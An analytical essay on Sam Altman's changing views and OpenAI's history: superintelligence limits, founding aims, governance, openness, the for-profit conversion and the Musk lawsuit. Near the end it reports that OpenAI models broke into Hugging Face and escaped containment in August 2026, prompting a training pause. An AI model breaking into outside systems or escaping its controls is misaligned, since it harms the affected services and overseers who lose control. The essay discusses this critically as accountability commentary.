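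He made the case at length on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he signed with Greg Brockman, the company's president. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quoted their statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

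As in 2016, Altman still thinks that a mind far above the human level could end up in charge. He and Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a harder position than that of *The Gentle Singularity*, which proposed solving alignment and then distributing the technology widely. He also still wants to narrow the gap between people and machines.

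Altman has changed his mind about how to narrow the gap between people and AI. In 2016 he wanted to "level up humans" to match AI, and in 2017 he wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped". He now proposes to hold AI back until people and their safeguards are ready, which makes sense only if companies can stop. His goal has also changed. In 2016 he saw humans ruling over AI as one of the two bad outcomes of a world without a merge, but now he wants people to stay in control.

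Critics quickly noticed gaps in his and Brockman's proposal. Constantin reported that the two had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Faisal added that they gave no timetable and no role to governments, whereas Dario Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that borrows OpenAI's title, called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits".

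OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, has problems too. It shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested the measure but acknowledged, according to Faisal, that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses what models gain from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because they come from its internal code. And a limit "relative to people" needs a human score, but skill at guessing the next word is an odd measure of a person's intelligence.

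Downes goes a little too far. A limit that moves can still be a real limit if someone independent decides when to move it. OpenAI had already paused work on its most capable models that September, even though this hurt the company somewhat. But so far nobody independent decides when to move the limits. Altman also has a personal interest in one of the conditions for loosening them, the growth of human abilities, because he co-founded Merge Labs, a company that aims to increase those abilities. He and Brockman have not said who would decide, if Merge Labs succeeds, whether its users had become capable enough to justify a smarter AI.

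## Why did Altman say OpenAI was needed, and has it kept to those reasons?

OpenAI's founders believed that someone would eventually build AI as capable as people, and that it mattered a great deal who built it first. When they announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said they were starting it because the world would need a laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They made it a nonprofit so that it could build value for everyone "rather than shareholders", and promised to share any patents and encourage their researchers to publish papers and code.

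Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a private 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk also had a personal reason for not wanting Google to be first. He testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for caring more about human survival than about AI's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

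### Building what one fears

If AGI is coming anyway, a careful laboratory that joins the race improves the odds that the winner will be careful. The usual objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Both can be true, and whether joining was a good idea depends on which effect is larger.

Whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk can be a close call, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AGI ends in disaster 20% of the time if a careless laboratory builds it first and 10% of the time if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with an even chance of winning cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both laboratories take less care, adding six percentage points to each figure, the risk becomes 21%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

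OpenAI was competing hard within two years of its founding. In July 2017 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk and Brockman a list of what the laboratory needed to build safe AGI, including the best AI results each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI (2024) published the email in a post meant to discredit Musk's lawsuit. Five years after the email, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later.

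Founders of rival companies have also reused OpenAI's founding argument. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each presented his new company as a safer way to build very powerful AI. During the 2026 trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk was himself building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he described, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman was in much the same position in 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI while warning of AI's dangers.

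None of this proves that OpenAI made the world less safe. Google had the money, the computers and DeepMind, and might have built the same systems a few years later with nobody to challenge it. Altman can fairly say that he prevented a Google monopoly, but it is hard to argue that OpenAI slowed anyone down.

### The elected board

Altman gave a good reason for his plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. He told Friend that if he weren't involved himself, he would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me". The New Atlantis, which quotes the remark, adds that Altman had been reading James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention for guidance.

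OpenAI has never held such an election. In November 2015, Altman proposed a much more ordinary arrangement to Musk, in which a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The board members would have had to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In a June 2015 email, Altman had suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer wasn't obvious.

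In a 2023 television interview quoted by The New Atlantis, Altman instead imagined representatives of major governments and "trusted international institutions" writing a document that developers would follow. The public would have a say only through their governments, and the document would be a set of rules for AI, not a board with the power to overrule OpenAI's management.

The New Atlantis doubted that either version could work, because democratic deliberation is slow and people can't deliberate well about a technology they haven't seen yet. Organizers would also have to stop people from voting twice. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, a company whose digital token is linked to a person's biometric data and is meant "for both utility and future governance", but its users have no vote over OpenAI. These difficulties justify not holding a world election, but they don't explain why OpenAI never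 tried something smaller, such as letting the public choose one director.

The events of November 2023 suggest that an election would not have been enough. OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it, but nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within days. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Elected directors might have had more public support, but the employees could still have threatened to leave.

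At the trial, Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He was talking about Musk, who had wanted more control over OpenAI. The November episode raises the same worry about Altman.

### How open was it meant to be?

Within weeks of the announcement, the founders began to qualify their promise of openness. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", according to VentureBeat.

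OpenAI first retreated publicly in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said the model was probably "totally safe", but that OpenAI hadn't known this and wanted society to come along with it. He regretted some of the company's language, which many people took for hype.

Altman later argued that openness would help OpenAI compete, much as Sutskever had argued that it would help with recruitment. In an October 2022 email, Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a rival did. He said this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the Musk case, and Willison (2026) reprinted it.

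*The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* (Cooperman, 2025) recounts that Altman, on a world tour, asked an audience in Munich whether they wanted OpenAI to open-source GPT-5. People shouted yes, and he told them "we're definitely not going to do that". In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, he conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history (AFP, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). That August, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run, but not the data it had trained them on. It still doesn't release its strongest models for download.

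Safety is a respectable reason for not releasing models for download. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The founders allowed for this in 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced their announcement on the day it came out, and in that copy they want AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page the phrase is now "as possible". Whoever made the change may only have been fixing a clumsy sentence, but they removed "safely", the word that best supports OpenAI's present policy.

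### From nonprofit to share offering

The nonprofit ran short of money. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune (2024), roughly an eighth of the amount pledged. Meanwhile the researchers found that bigger computers gave better results, and in 2017 they realized they would need billions of dollars.

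Even that guess was far too low. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a capital cost of $12 million, and estimated that less than $10 billion in hardware would be enough for AGI.

By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed that summer that the next step was a for-profit company, then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. In September he registered such a company as a public benefit corporation, meaning its legal purpose includes a stated public good. The others rejected his terms, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018. OpenAI published this history to win an argument and chose which emails to include, but Musk's registration of the company is a matter of record.

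In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the earliest ones, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested that year. A cap of 100 times is generous, since someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion, but it did give the nonprofit a claim on the extreme profits that AGI was supposed to produce.

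In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned this company into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form Musk had registered eight years earlier. By May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, AP reported. It was aiming to go public in the last quarter of the year at a $1 trillion valuation, according to International Business Times UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

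Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI was a nonprofit "because we thought we were going to be a research lab", with no product, no revenue and no plan for either. By his account, OpenAI then learned how much better models became with scale, and needed a structure that could pay for larger ones. He said that if he had known then what he knows now, he would "of course" have set it up differently.

This is believable about the money, given how badly Sutskever underestimated the cost. The claim that nobody had thought about becoming a company is less convincing. Three weeks before the announcement, Musk wrote to Altman that the structure didn't "seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. The founders turned down this alternative, then used the nonprofit form to tell the public and the researchers they were recruiting that they would not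 be tempted by money. An early version of OpenAI's *Mission* page described a staff of 60 dedicated to the work "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024. By the time of the trial, two of his claims remained. One was breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had taken donations for a charitable purpose and then abandoned it. The other was unjust enrichment. He wanted the defendants to surrender as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

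Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes, which the judge quoted in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Afterwards Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). "B-corp" is a loose name for a public benefit corporation. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm sixteen months after the assurance, and Brockman's stake is now worth about $30 billion.

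OpenAI replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that he had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he ran it. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that donors generally can't sue when a charity changes course, and that Musk would need to show someone had explicitly promised him there would never be a for-profit subsidiary. Brunson also said that the nonprofit keeps all the gains from the business, which can't be right if Brockman alone owns about 3.5% of it.

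On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

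OpenAI therefore won without a court deciding whether it had broken its promise. Brockman's notes are good evidence that he and Altman misled Musk in late 2017, or at least that Brockman thought they had. Whether they misled the public is a separate question, since they announced the capped-profit company in 2019 and anyone who objected could have said so then.

### Sharing the benefits

Altman's most concrete idea in 2016 for spreading the gains from AI was the stipend that Lashinsky singled out, paid to everyone once robots do the work. Altman later backed a study that gave people cash. His main argument for the stipend was that it would free the one person in a million who could create the next Apple, but no study of a practical size could test that. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person. Because most adults can still find paid work, a trial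 held now also can't show what people would do in an economy without jobs. The stipend would need funding too. According to The New Atlantis, Altman predicted in 2021 that AI would create "phenomenal wealth" while the price of many kinds of labor fell toward zero, and that policy would have to change drastically to distribute the money. Cooperman quotes him warning that otherwise "most people will end up worse off than they are today". OpenAI can't levy taxes, but it can give money away through its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which it described as "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" in a statement to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

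### Safety before self-interest

OpenAI has paused training for safety reasons, which many critics doubted any company in a race would do. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, it said it had paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said "We will not put the world in harm's way" and argued that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it.

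The August pause lasted two weeks, less than 4% of a year, and came only after an accident. Still, OpenAI lost time against its competitors by pausing, and a company that cared only about winning would have kept going.

The accident is the main evidence on the other side. Altman told Fortune it was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, and said AI companies should be more open about reporting and investigating serious accidents.

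He also said that OpenAI must be willing to slow down or to keep its most powerful systems unreleased. Delaying a release would count in OpenAI's favor, because it would fit the founders' promise to put a good outcome ahead of self-interest. But Altman's standard also covers training, and by that standard OpenAI should not yet have trained the models that escaped, since it could not reliably contain them.

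Holding models back also conflicts with "iterative deployment", which Altman called one of OpenAI's best decisions ever in his anniversary post for the company. It means releasing early versions so that people and society can adapt as AI improves. He applied it to ChatGPT, pushing to launch with the weaker GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 in a chat window would have felt to most people like a machine passing the Turing test. The method works only while each new model is safe enough to release. If OpenAI kept its strongest models to itself because they were too dangerous to release, one company would control some of the most powerful AI in the world, which is the position Altman wanted to keep Google from reaching in 2015.
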